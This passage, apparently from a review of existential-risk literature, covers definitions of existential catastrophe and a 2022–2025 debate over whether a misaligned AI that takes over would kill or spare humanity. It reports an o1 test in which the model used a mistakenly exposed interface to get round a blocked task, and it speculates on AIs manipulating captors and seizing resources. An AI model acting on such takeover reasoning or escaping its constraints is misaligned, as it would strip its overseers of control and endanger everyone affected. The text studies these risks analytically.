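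Ord also considers a reading on which potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course. This doesn't work for tyrannies either. We fear them largely because we don't expect the people in charge to follow the best course, but on this reading we have to assume that they will. Greaves concludes that "potential" makes sense only as another name for expected value, so it is less confusing to talk about expected value directly.

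Ord's 2020 definition differs from the one he wrote with Cotton-Barratt in 2015 because he intends the loss to be permanent. Greaves illustrates the difference with a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them throughout their lives. They outnumber the expected number of people who will live after 2200, but they have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal. The expected value lost could be as great as in extinction, so this is an existential catastrophe under the 2015 definition but not under Ord's. Greaves also adds permanence to her own definition, arguing that nobody is actually worried about a short burst of suffering on this scale. That is reasonable for directing attention to realistic cases, but it isn't morally neutral. Someone whose main aim is to prevent suffering would care about how much suffering there was, not whether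 life returned to normal afterwards.

### The case for counting only extinction

These complications are an argument for a narrower target. It is clear what would have to happen for humans to go extinct. Judging whether a dictatorship had removed 60 per cent of the future's expected value would require a forecast of everything that might follow it and a theory of how good each possibility would be. Even Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend using the term "extinction risk" whenever it will do, because everyone understands it.

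Researchers can also study extinction without agreeing on what future humanity should aim for. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies extinction risks by how they start causing damage, how they grow into a global catastrophe, and how they reach everyone. Each stage offers a chance to avert extinction, by preventing the disaster, responding to it or making sure that some people survive it. People who want to settle the galaxy and people who would be happy for humans to stay on Earth could both use this classification.

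Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that what they call the techno-utopian approach has dominated existential-risk studies since Bostrom's early papers. The approach combines transhumanism, which values transforming humans into more capable and happier beings, with total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. As a result, they say, existential risk has come to mean the risk of losing one particular future. If humans lived sustainably and fairly on Earth for the next billion years without major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's classification, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

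Cremer and Kemp propose separating three subjects: extinction ethics, which covers what would be good or bad about human extinction; existential ethics, which covers what is good or bad in different forms of society; and the study of how extinction and global catastrophes might come about. In the 2024 version of their paper, they add that a definition based on lost value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system".

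Cremer and Kemp's evidence that this group is unusual is suggestive but incomplete. In one survey they cite, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their consequences, and total utilitarians must be a smaller group still. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many of the wider public would accept transhumanist ideas. They also grant that an unpopular view may be true, but they argue that relying on a single unusual view is risky when people disagree so much about morality and the decisions affect everyone. A defender could answer that a small group may reasonably concentrate on a neglected concern while the rest of society attends to others. This answer becomes weaker as the group gains influence over governments,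 and Cremer and Kemp point out that its ideas had already reached a report by the UN Secretary-General.

The peaceful billion years is a good example, but it is a stronger objection to Maxipok than to Bostrom's definition. Two outcomes can belong to the same category without being equally bad, just as theft and murder are both crimes. But Maxipok, if followed literally, would allow us to accept a slightly higher chance of nuclear extinction in return for a larger reduction in the chance of a peaceful and technologically modest future, a trade few people would want.

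The proposed separation also has limits. An epidemiologist can work out how a pathogen might reach everyone without any view about the value of the long-run future. But somebody has to decide which outcomes are worth studying, and limiting the field to extinction would mean deciding not to study permanent tyranny. Greaves suggests a compromise that gives Cremer and Kemp much of what they want. The general concept can remain a value judgement, which researchers use to pick out events that deserve attention, such as a dictatorship made permanent by AI. They can then analyse in more neutral terms how likely each event is and how it would unfold.

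### One extinction, three verdicts

Another advantage of a narrow target is that people with very different moral views want to avoid extinction, though their agreement depends on how extinction happens.

On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because it makes people suffer and cuts their lives short. The absence of humans afterwards is neither good nor bad. On a further-loss view, which Parfit and Bostrom both hold, that absence is an additional loss, perhaps a far greater one. A pro-extinctionist view holds that it would be better if humans no longer existed, either because life contains so much suffering or because we do so much harm to other species.

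| What the AI does | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone violently | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Terrible, and far worse because the future is lost too | The killing is terrible, but the world is better without humans afterwards |
| Kills everyone instantly and without pain | Bad if death harms the person who dies | Bad either way, because of the lost future | Most would still condemn it for cutting lives short |
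| Persuades everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children | Not bad, if nobody suffers as a result | A vast loss | Good, or at least better than carrying on |

Most pro-extinctionists have as much reason as anyone to oppose an AI that would kill everyone. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, argues that it is always a harm to be born, but he accepts letting humanity die out through childlessness, not killing people. A few radical environmentalists do advocate mass murder, but they are exceptions.

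The agreement covers the violent case, which most people imagine when they hear that AI might kill everyone, but not how much worse extinction is than other disasters. Someone with an equivalence view thinks a war that kills 99 per cent of people is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone, which Parfit denied. They might also count the despair of people who knew that theirs was the last generation. They would gladly help to prevent a pandemic that could kill billions, but would see little reason to pay extra for a shelter to keep a few thousand people alive through it so that humanity could start again. A broad coalition can therefore support work against large catastrophes without supporting the special priority that longtermists give to extinction.

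### The case for a broader target

The main argument for a broader concept is that survival covers such a wide range of futures. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, wanted to make those futures a field of study. They define a civilisation's long-term trajectory as its path through the entire period in which it could continue to exist, so a civilisation that dies early still has a trajectory that one can compare with what might have been. They describe four types:

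- In a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is now into the distant future.
- In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events do it serious harm.
- In a technological transformation trajectory, radical new technology puts it on a fundamentally different course.
- In an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond the Earth into the parts of the cosmos it can reach.

Baum and colleagues find that the status quo is unlikely to last, partly because of slow astronomical processes, and that several versions of the other three trajectories are possible. If civilisation is going to be transformed in any case, working only on keeping humans alive leaves open what kind of future they or their successors will have. Baum and colleagues conclude that some current actions may be able to affect the long-term trajectory, but that whether to take them depends on both facts and ethics. Evidence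 about how long such effects would last came later.

A broad target covers gains as well as losses, and Greaves shows that pursuing gains and avoiding losses are often the same thing. Suppose the future would be worth 100 if some event happened, such as the development of safe and friendly advanced AI, and 10 if it didn't, and that the event has an even chance of happening. The expected value of the future is then 55. It will rise by 45 if the event happens and fall by 45 if it doesn't, a change of 82 per cent either way. Raising the probability of the event therefore both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

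This symmetry disappears when success is already likely. With a 95 per cent chance of success, expected value is 95.5, so success would add only 4.5, while failure would subtract 85.5. It then makes more sense to describe the project as avoiding a catastrophe than as bringing about a triumph. People who disagree about the odds may therefore describe the same project differently.

### Whether survival is good in expectation

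The argument so far depends on the assumption that a future with humans in it would, on average, be worth having. In 2018, Brauner and Grosse-Holz examined this assumption in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. For most of their argument, they assume that welfare is what matters, that it adds up across individuals, and that it counts equally whenever it occurs. Nearly all the beings who might ever live would live in futures where humans or their descendants settle space, so under these assumptions the question is whether those futures would contain more good than bad.

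Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin by imagining that today's world spread to other planets. Most people seem fairly content with their lives. Most farmed animals live on factory farms, where their lives are probably not worth living. Wild animals are harder to judge, but many small ones die painful deaths soon after birth. Vertebrates outnumber humans by about ten thousand to one, and insects and spiders by at least a hundred million to one. Whether this future is good therefore depends on how much each animal counts. In their model, it is good if we weight animals by their number of neurons and bad if we weight them by the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a human's neurons counts for a ten-thousandth of a human on the first method and a hundredth on the second. Nobody knows which method is right, so we can't tell from this exercise whether the future would be good.

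Their main argument starts instead from what future people will want, and whoever settles space will have very powerful tools for getting it. Their wishes for others might match what we would want after long and careful reflection, or they might concern things we regard as neither good nor bad. They are much less likely to see good precisely where we see bad, because there are so many other ways to differ. Resources spent on purpose will therefore tend to produce things we'd approve of or wouldn't mind. Some people might create minds designed for bliss and a few sadists might create minds designed for agony, but there should be more of the former.

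Terrible things happen without anybody wanting them. People developed factory farming to get meat, not to hurt animals, yet it causes enormous suffering. A future civilisation might create huge numbers of digital minds to work, run experiments or provide entertainment. If these minds can feel and their owners don't care, the minds could easily outnumber everyone enjoying the future, and their suffering could outweigh that enjoyment.

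Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer three grounds for hope. First, evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, but designed minds need not inherit that bias. Second, even a little concern for digital workers should be enough for their creators to give them pleasant lives. Third, a mind designed for happiness would produce far more happiness with the same resources than a mind designed for work would produce happiness or suffering, so a little deliberate kindness might outweigh a lot of indifference. All three are little more than plausible. Factory farming is evidence against the second, since it has grown for decades in societies where many people care a little about animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz claim only that settling space looks good on a majority of welfare-based views, though "not overwhelming majority".

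Even if they are right, a defender of Maxipok would need a stronger result. Some overlap between future people's values and ours is enough to make survival worth having, but it doesn't show that surviving civilisations will converge on the best possible future.

### Leaving the decision to our descendants

A common reply to doubts about the future is that we don't have to resolve them now. If humanity survives and wiser people later conclude that settling space would be a disaster, they can decide not to do it, but extinction would leave nobody to make that choice. Survival therefore has option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information.

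Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this argument but think it adds little. Our descendants would have to understand the consequences of settlement better than we do and have values good enough to care about them. They would also have to act on that judgement against strong economic pressure, and coordinate so well that no group left anyway. People who could do all this would probably have settled space well. The worst futures are likely to be controlled by cruel or indifferent agents, such as a misaligned AI, and those agents wouldn't use the option.

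Suppose that half of all possible futures are worth +1 and half are worth −1, so that the average is zero. If people in every bad future would see the problem and stop, the bad futures would be worth zero and the average would rise to 0.5. If they would do so in only one bad future in ten, the average would rise to 0.05. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's own model estimates a similar option value, 0.07, given a 90 per cent chance that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9.

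This number is small but positive. It may be enough to persuade someone who is truly undecided, but not someone who expects the future to be very bad. It also depends on how well future societies reason and cooperate, so anyone who relies on option value has a reason to improve those abilities as well as to prevent extinction.

The rest of their case relies on such improvements even more. Most disasters that could kill everyone are far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people and leave survivors. Those survivors might have worse values than ours, or develop dangerous technologies during an arms race. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing these lesser catastrophes is worth about half as much, for the long term, as preventing extinction. They add that many efforts to prevent extinction also promote peace and international cooperation. These are good reasons to support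 such efforts, but they concern the quality of the future, so someone who thought that only survival could have lasting effects could not consistently appeal to them.

### The priority of preventing suffering

People who give priority to preventing suffering can accept nearly all of these forecasts and still reject the conclusion. Suppose a settled universe would contain fifty units of happiness for every unit of suffering. It would be very good if both counted equally, but if a unit of suffering matters a hundred times as much as a unit of happiness, it would be worse than an empty universe, and would get worse as the civilisation grew. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that settling space may look undesirable on a view that gives very little weight to creating happiness, even if the future is much better than the present.

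They reply that such a person still has some reasons to help humanity survive. If the universe already contains suffering, our descendants might be able to relieve it. If humans don't settle space, others with less compassion might do so instead. Efforts against extinction also make war and chaos less likely, which should reduce the chance of the worst outcomes. They then construct the most sceptical view they can by combining a strong focus on suffering with unusual values and complete moral certainty. On that view, they find that targeted work against extinction is roughly neutral, which is far from the positive value in their title but also some way from harmful.

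Brauner and Grosse-Holz restrict their overall conclusion to extinction from causes other than AI, because a misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably go on to settle space itself. It might create vast numbers of digital minds for its own purposes, without caring how they felt. Someone who would prefer an empty universe to one settled by humans therefore has no reason to welcome an AI takeover, and may have a stronger reason than most people to prevent it.

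Other arguments for caution don't require any particular theory of value. JoA (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, highlights an article by Simon Knutsson, who argues that measures against one risk can increase another, and that resources spent on one can't be spent on the other. For instance, making civilisation more likely to survive also gives it more time to produce suffering on an enormous scale. The strength of this objection depends on how likely such suffering is and whether the same work also makes it less likely, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz believe.

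Many people are unsure how to weigh happiness against suffering. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, concludes that the value of reducing extinction risk depends partly on how one divides one's confidence between totalism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and asymmetric views, which don't treat good and bad lives alike. It also depends on how often a global catastrophe would lead to extinction. If catastrophes rarely would, working to prevent them mostly averts a damaged future instead of an empty one, and Rozendal expects that damage to be bad for the long term. This gives people who are uncertain whether survival is good a reason to work on the same dangers.

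A more radical argument holds that if we should give extra weight to the preferences of the people who are most afraid of a bad outcome, then a small chance of a horrific future might justify extreme precautions, possibly even hastening human extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, non-identity, and extinction*, dispute that we need to take other people's attitudes to risk into account at all. They also argue that the idea is hard to apply to future people, because our choices affect who will exist, so there is no fixed group whose fears we could consult before choosing. They add that we shouldn't work to hasten extinction even if a good deal of risk aversion is justified.

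For someone who gives priority to preventing suffering, the more practical alternative is to work on what happens if humanity survives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention efforts to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, and AI safety research aimed at the worst cases. They think work against extinction is usually more urgent because we know of specific dangers this century. A single success would also matter for millions of years, while an improvement in today's values might fade. But they don't know how large this advantage is, and they recommend that people who care about the long-term future support both kinds of work.

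## Whether a misaligned AI would leave humans alive, 2022 to 2025

If AI takeover nearly always leads to human extinction, people who want to prevent extinction and people who want humans to keep control have the same reason to worry about AI. If an AI would usually leave humans alive, people concerned only with extinction have less reason to worry about takeover. Between 2023 and 2025, a small group of AI researchers argued about which outcome is more likely, mostly in blog posts and comments.

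### The argument from indifference

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares asks why an AI would bother to kill humans if it were completely indifferent to them and could achieve its goals better with more resources. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence.

One reason is energy. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere would release about ten times as much energy as sunlight provides to that area in a day. Extra energy early on would help the AI think, design and build faster, so it could reach some galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

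Soares argues that everyone would die even if the AI left the biosphere alone, because it would also want the Sun. If it surrounded the Sun with energy collectors or took it apart, the Earth would freeze. An AI that cares about nothing on Earth would take both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as each yields more energy than it takes to collect, even though the biosphere contains almost nothing compared with the rest of the universe.

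Soares's other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier for the AI than watching them indefinitely while clever people tried to evade the surveillance.

Usefulness wouldn't protect us for long either. People keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's matter into something more useful, and the number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented. A sufficiently capable AI could turn the matter in our bodies into a better trading partner, or into a machine that didn't need to be paid. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around. Soares agrees that an AI that felt this way about humans wouldn't kill us. But he thinks that making an AI care about us even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its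 goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

### The price of sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), a co-founder of MIRI, defended one step of this argument in an essay first posted on Twitter. He was answering enthusiasts for rapid AI development who claim that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big.

An AI that enclosed the Sun would have to give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy, or one part in 2.2 billion, to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. This fraction is r²/4d², where r is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, because the Earth blocks a disc of area πr² on a sphere of area 4πd². Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion and won't send you $77, the same fraction of his fortune, just because he can afford it.

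Offering an AI something in return for sparing humans may not help. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and Sylvania makes most of the hot dogs, they can trade and have the same meals for 25 and 45 hours of labour respectively. But this calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist, so it doesn't show that Freedonia gains more from trading with the Sylvanians than from taking their land. Similarly, the potential gains from trade didn't keep horses from being sent to glue factories. Trade would protect humans only if the AI gained more from what humans did with their sunlight than from using that sunlight directly.

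In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Matthew Barnett objected that violence has drawbacks for the attacker too. The victims fight back, laws and norms may forbid the attack, and other agents learn not to trust the attacker. These drawbacks could deter AIs that were only somewhat stronger than humans and depended on one another's trust, but they would matter much less to a single superintelligence with overwhelming power.

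The argument also requires at least one superintelligence that wants nearly all the sunlight rather than a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky expects one partly because a company whose AI escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody would regard it as a failure and build another. He also argues that an AI whose goals have a hundred parts would want the whole Sun if more energy could always satisfy even one part slightly better.

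Yudkowsky's evidence from an actual system is a test of o1, then OpenAI's latest model. In a hacking exercise, o1 had to retrieve a piece of text from another program, but a bug prevented that program from starting. The model searched the network, found a control interface that the testers had exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky concludes that training a system to solve hard problems also makes it tenacious. The incident supports this conclusion, but it is weaker evidence about what goals a system would develop on its own, because the testers had given o1 its goal.

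Yudkowsky says the comparison with Arnault refutes only the argument from size. Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive biscuit, so whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Eight billion human bodies at 100 watts each need 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so an AI that wanted to keep us alive could do so even in a much smaller solar system.

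One commenter estimated that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, over a million times the $77 in the example, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another replied that Arnault chooses his causes, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, and that humans would have no special claim on an AI's generosity. Others thought humans might have such a claim because they created the AI.

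### What sparing humans would cost

In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares's post. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion.

For a misaligned AI, the main drawback of keeping humans alive would be delay. If it industrialised as fast as possible, it would wreck the climate and kill many people as a by-product. Christiano considers this both more plausible and more important than the AI enclosing the Sun. Keeping the Earth liveable would slow the AI down, but he guessed the delay would be more like a month than a year.

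Christiano doesn't explain how he gets such a small fraction from a month's delay, but Bostrom's method of estimating the loss from delay gives a similar answer. If accessible resources remain useful for one billion years, a month's delay loses about one part in 12 billion of their value. If they remain useful for ten billion years, it loses about one part in 120 billion. A year's delay would lose at most one billionth in either case.

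The other gains are smaller still. Soares recalled a figure that put the energy in the biosphere's fuel at about ten days of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The whole Sun emits that much in less than a thousandth of a second, and Christiano calls it a rounding error. He also thinks that a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely. Carl Shulman, who agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment, added that several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with keeping that person fed.

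When an AI gains so little by killing humans, even a very weak preference about them could decide whether they survive. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that human societies would willingly spend far more than that to preserve the environment or respect gods that most people are fairly sure don't exist. By the same reasoning, an AI with a slight preference for a world without humans could act on that preference too.

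Soares's argument can be valid even if we can't learn much from it about what a real AI would do. It applies to an AI that doesn't care about humans at all, and Christiano thinks we have little reason to be confident that an AI would be like that.

If an AI could spare humans by giving them a billionth of accessible resources, however, their survival would make almost no difference to who controls the long-run future. Soares says he hasn't thought much about whether a few people might survive on a converted asteroid, because he cares far more about the rest of the universe. Christiano cares about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation as well as whether people literally die. Someone whose main concern is the people alive today has much more reason to ask whether an AI would spare them.

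### Three other reasons to kill

Christiano still thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. He thought each of three causes was more likely than simple indifference.

He thinks the most likely of these is conflict between powerful AIs. If all the AIs cooperate, finishing their expansion a few days earlier gains them almost nothing. But if two AIs are at war, a few days might determine which of them gets most of the universe. Neither could then slow down for us without risking defeat, even if both would have preferred to keep us alive.

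Another danger is an AI that is strong enough to attempt a takeover but too weak to win safely. It might threaten mass killing to make people back down, and then carry out the threat. It might also be unable to keep humans harmless without killing them, whereas a far more capable AI could guard them.

The last is that AIs may want things that are incompatible with our survival. They might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or care so much about the near future that a month's delay would seem a serious loss. They might also dislike humans.

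Soares replied that he didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the cause of human deaths that Christiano ranked first is less likely. A dominant AI would also have less strategic reason to kill people, so their survival would depend even more on whether it cared about them at all.

### A share of the budget or another galaxy

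Both sides accept that an AI with no reason to spare humans would let them die, and that a billionth of its resources would usually be enough to save them. They disagree about whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would use that much to save them.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks a misaligned AI might well leave humans alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month. Preserving the Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources. Keeping people alive in shelters would take less, and running them as uploads might take only a trillionth.

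A commenter objected that this argument confuses caring a little about something with giving it a small share of the budget. Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies and must give up one to save the Earth. That is only a billionth of the total, but it is still a hundred billion stars. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than devoting 1 per cent of their pantry to apples.

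Two simple decision rules illustrate the difference. Under a fixed-share rule, the AI divides its resources among the things it cares about and humans always get a billionth. They get the same share whether it controls one planet or a billion galaxies. Under a maximising rule, the AI adds up the value of everything it could make and chooses whatever gives the largest total. Let R be the value to the AI of all the resources it could use, c the fraction of that value it loses by saving humans, and h the value it places on saving them. It saves humans only if

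h > c × R.

However small c is, c × R increases as more of the universe comes within reach. The AI must therefore place a very large absolute value on humans, even if that value is small compared with everything else it wants.

A reader of Redwood Research's copy of the post imagined an AI that loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses for its own purposes. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, as many as it would gain from eight million stars. The AI therefore wouldn't kill everyone to get the solar system, and the reader thought it would also accept a slower expansion.

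That second conclusion depends on how many stars the AI can reach. With a billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, even a trillionth of the total is 100 million stars, which are worth 100 billion points. Because it maximises points, this AI would kill everyone even if sparing them took only a trillionth of its resources, which Christiano thought might be enough. If it lost 100 points per death, it would give up a trillionth of its resources to spare them, but not a billionth.

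Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming a taste for variety or that each extra galaxy would matter less than the last. He distinguished caring enough to give up a small share of one's resources from having a preference so slight that the chance of another galaxy would outweigh it. He agreed that a mind that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the humans who happened to be there. But people often care about more than that. Even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, and Greenblatt thought an AI might have similar respect for beings that already exist.

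One critic described this as scope insensitivity, the human tendency to give too little weight to how large a benefit is. They argued that a superintelligence was unlikely to share it, because applying it generally would damage many other abilities. Greenblatt didn't think it was obvious that advanced minds would value resources in proportion to their quantity, or care only about how matter ended up. The critic may be right that a capable AI must compare large quantities accurately, but such an AI could still refuse to kill people to gain a galaxy.

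An AI that cared slightly about humans could still fail to keep them alive for other reasons. Another commenter suggested that it might care equally about an enormous number of things and not have room for all of them. Greenblatt listed impatience, industrial races between AIs and neglect. People and organisations rarely get round to tiny priorities unrelated to their other work, even when these would take very few resources, though he thought AIs engaged in a huge expansion might do better.

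### Caring in the wrong way

Yudkowsky and Soares presented their case to a wider public in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 5*, the printed text covers why an AI would wipe us out, why it wouldn't just leave us alone, and whether we would be valuable trading partners. In the online supplement, under the heading *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they answer that AIs won't care in the way that matters.

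Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that picks up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings. One is a preference that free people get what they want, and the AI devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to satisfying it. Christiano and Greenblatt hope for much this sort of AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares still expect it to go wrong.

One problem is that preferences affect each other. Humans who want to preserve nature might, if they could, remove parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change us in some ways too. Another problem is that "free people getting what they want" could mean many things. Yudkowsky and Soares give three examples, which they don't intend as predictions. The AI might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might keep everyone under the moral values of the 2020s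 for tens of thousands of years. It might count almost all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

Christiano had answered a similar argument from Soares in 2023. He argued that if people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated what they were doing, most people would try something else, and that an AI wouldn't need a complete theory of human values to discover that humans don't want to die. Soares replied that people might agree to each step of a process and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. But the exchange moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep existing humans alive and warp them.

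Some of the disagreement about how many people would die is about definitions, namely which altered survivors count as the same people. Soares doesn't think an AI would have spared us if it replaced us with an improved imitation. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI changes someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent.

### Where the preferences would come from

These arguments rest on a disagreement about how minds come to care about anything. Christiano starts from humans, the only highly intelligent species we know. He thinks we would devote well over a millionth of our resources to protecting the preferences of weaker creatures, although we also do them a great deal of harm. No one designed us to be kind, and our preferences are varied and messy. If an AI's preferences are similarly messy, at least a trillionth of them could easily include some kindness.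 Developers also train AIs on human writing and reward them for treating people well, so Christiano sees no reason to be confident that AIs will care a million times less than we do.

On Christiano's account, Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a collection of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to exchange favours and our use of empathy to understand others, and thinks machines trained differently would be extremely unlikely to repeat them. Christiano replies that a long list of separate causes makes kindness seem less peculiar, because other minds could have their own causes of kindness. He was more impressed by the point that evolution had little time to keep shaping humans after they became intelligent, whereas developers go on training an AI as it becomes smarter. But he thinks continued training would remove kindness only if kindness was a disadvantage.

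Soares doubts that messy preferences would do much to protect humans. In a 2023 parable that he reprints in the book's online supplement, engineers reassure themselves that their AI's values will be complex. The AI burns the biosphere, takes the Sun's hydrogen and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches. No two of the puppets' speeches are alike, so the AI's values are complex, but they contain nothing we would recognise as kindness. The parable illustrates that complexity isn't enough to protect humans, though it doesn't show how often complex values would include some concern for existing people.

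Oliver Habryka, also in the 2023 exchange, thought that an AI might begin with something like human kindness and lose it through reflection. As it learned more, it might decide that ideas such as "existing people" and "preferences" were confused, much as modern people no longer organise their lives around their ancestors' gods. Its mature version of kindness might favour some idealised being over us. Another participant replied that an AI that started out kind would try to avoid changing itself in ways it would find horrifying. This would help only if the AI could foresee the result and would be horrified by much the same things as we would.

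Current models provide limited evidence for either side. The supplement argues that AIs trained on human data learn concepts such as love and friendship without coming to pursue love and friendship as humans understand them. It cites chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic users psychotic. This is a reason to doubt that human data and friendly training reliably produce concern for people's welfare. But Christiano's argument requires only a trace of concern, which a system can have even if it behaves badly in some conversations.

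The supplement also warns that an AI's good behaviour today is weak evidence of what it would do with vastly more power and more options. This is a fair objection to treating a polite chatbot as safe, but for the same reason, a harmful chatbot is weak evidence that a future superintelligence would have no concern for humans at all.

### From slight caring to a probability

Greenblatt put numbers on these considerations in notes he called low-effort and very speculative. He gave an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because someone else gave them a reason to. He gave a 20 per cent chance that such a small motivation wouldn't be enough, which makes the chance that AIs have it and it is enough about 70 per cent. After also allowing for stronger motivations and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimated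 a 15 per cent chance that industrial expansion would cause human extinction after a takeover.

He added about 4 percentage points for AIs that actively want to kill humans or change them beyond recognition, and roughly 5 for killing during the takeover, which brings the total to about 25 per cent. If extinction didn't happen, he expected around 35 per cent of people to die. The expected share of people killed is then 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or about half.

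Some readers thought Greenblatt had underestimated the risk that an AI would kill people during the takeover itself. They argued that any AI that wasn't yet all-powerful would face threats from sabotage, missiles or a rival AI, and could remove them all with an engineered virus. Greenblatt replied that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless and that killing large numbers of people early on could provoke a stronger response, so an AI might do better to build up its power gradually until it no longer mattered what humans did. His critics answered that coup leaders usually need people to rule over, while an AI with enough robots would not. This makes coups a poor guide to how an AI would treat people once it had won, but a cautious AI might still avoid mass killing while it could lose.

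Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic in later comments. He raised his estimate to perhaps a 35 per cent chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity or do something similarly bad to them. He also saw only about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He had more hope that other civilisations would compensate the AIs for doing so.

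## Whether other civilisations would pay for human survival, 2022 to 2025

An AI that cared nothing about humans might still keep them alive if someone paid it to. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt suggests that aliens, the operators of a simulation, or agents in places the AI can never reach might have reasons to pay. The chance that a takeover ends in human extinction therefore depends partly on who else exists and what they want.

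### Why humans can't make the deal themselves

In a 2022 essay, Soares argued against the idea that advanced AIs would treat humans well because of the way they make decisions. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice will cause. Soares favours logical decision theory, under which an agent also considers that others may act on predictions of its choice. Newcomb's problem shows the difference. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and usually finds that box empty. A logical reasoner takes only the closed box and usually gets the million. This is the better policy as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

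Some people inferred that logical reasoners are cooperative by nature. Soares replied that they cooperate only when cooperating gets them more of what they want. For example, in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor fills the closed box regardless of what it expects you to do, a logical reasoner takes both boxes.

Soares then imagined people who have locked up an AI that wants only to make paperclips, the field's stock example of a worthless goal. They offer to release it in return for half the universe. They examine it, guess that there is a 50 per cent chance it will keep its word, and let it out, because a quarter of the universe in expectation is more than they hope to get from the next AI. But they would have released an AI that planned to cheat on the same grounds, and by keeping the whole universe it could make twice as many paperclips. The bargain works only if they can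 tell an honest AI from a cheat, and Soares thinks that anyone who understood an AI that well could build a friendly one instead. In practice, he expects the AI to manipulate its captors long before they reach this point. If he is right, any payment for human survival would have to come from someone other than the people bargaining with the AI.

### Selling humans to aliens

The most ordinary kind of deal is a sale. Before it strips the Earth, the AI scans people's brains and stores the results, or keeps some humans alive. Much later it meets an alien civilisation, some of whose members will trade resources for humans. Both sides can inspect what they are getting, so the AI needs no unusual decision theory. It only has to want more resources and to think, before it destroys us, that a possible sale is worth the few resources needed to preserve us.

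Soares thought people hoping for rescue by trade should discuss this possibility before any more exotic one, but he described it as relying on the compassion of strangers. The AI would still have taken everything humans could have reached, and some friendly aliens might then give a few of us somewhere to live.

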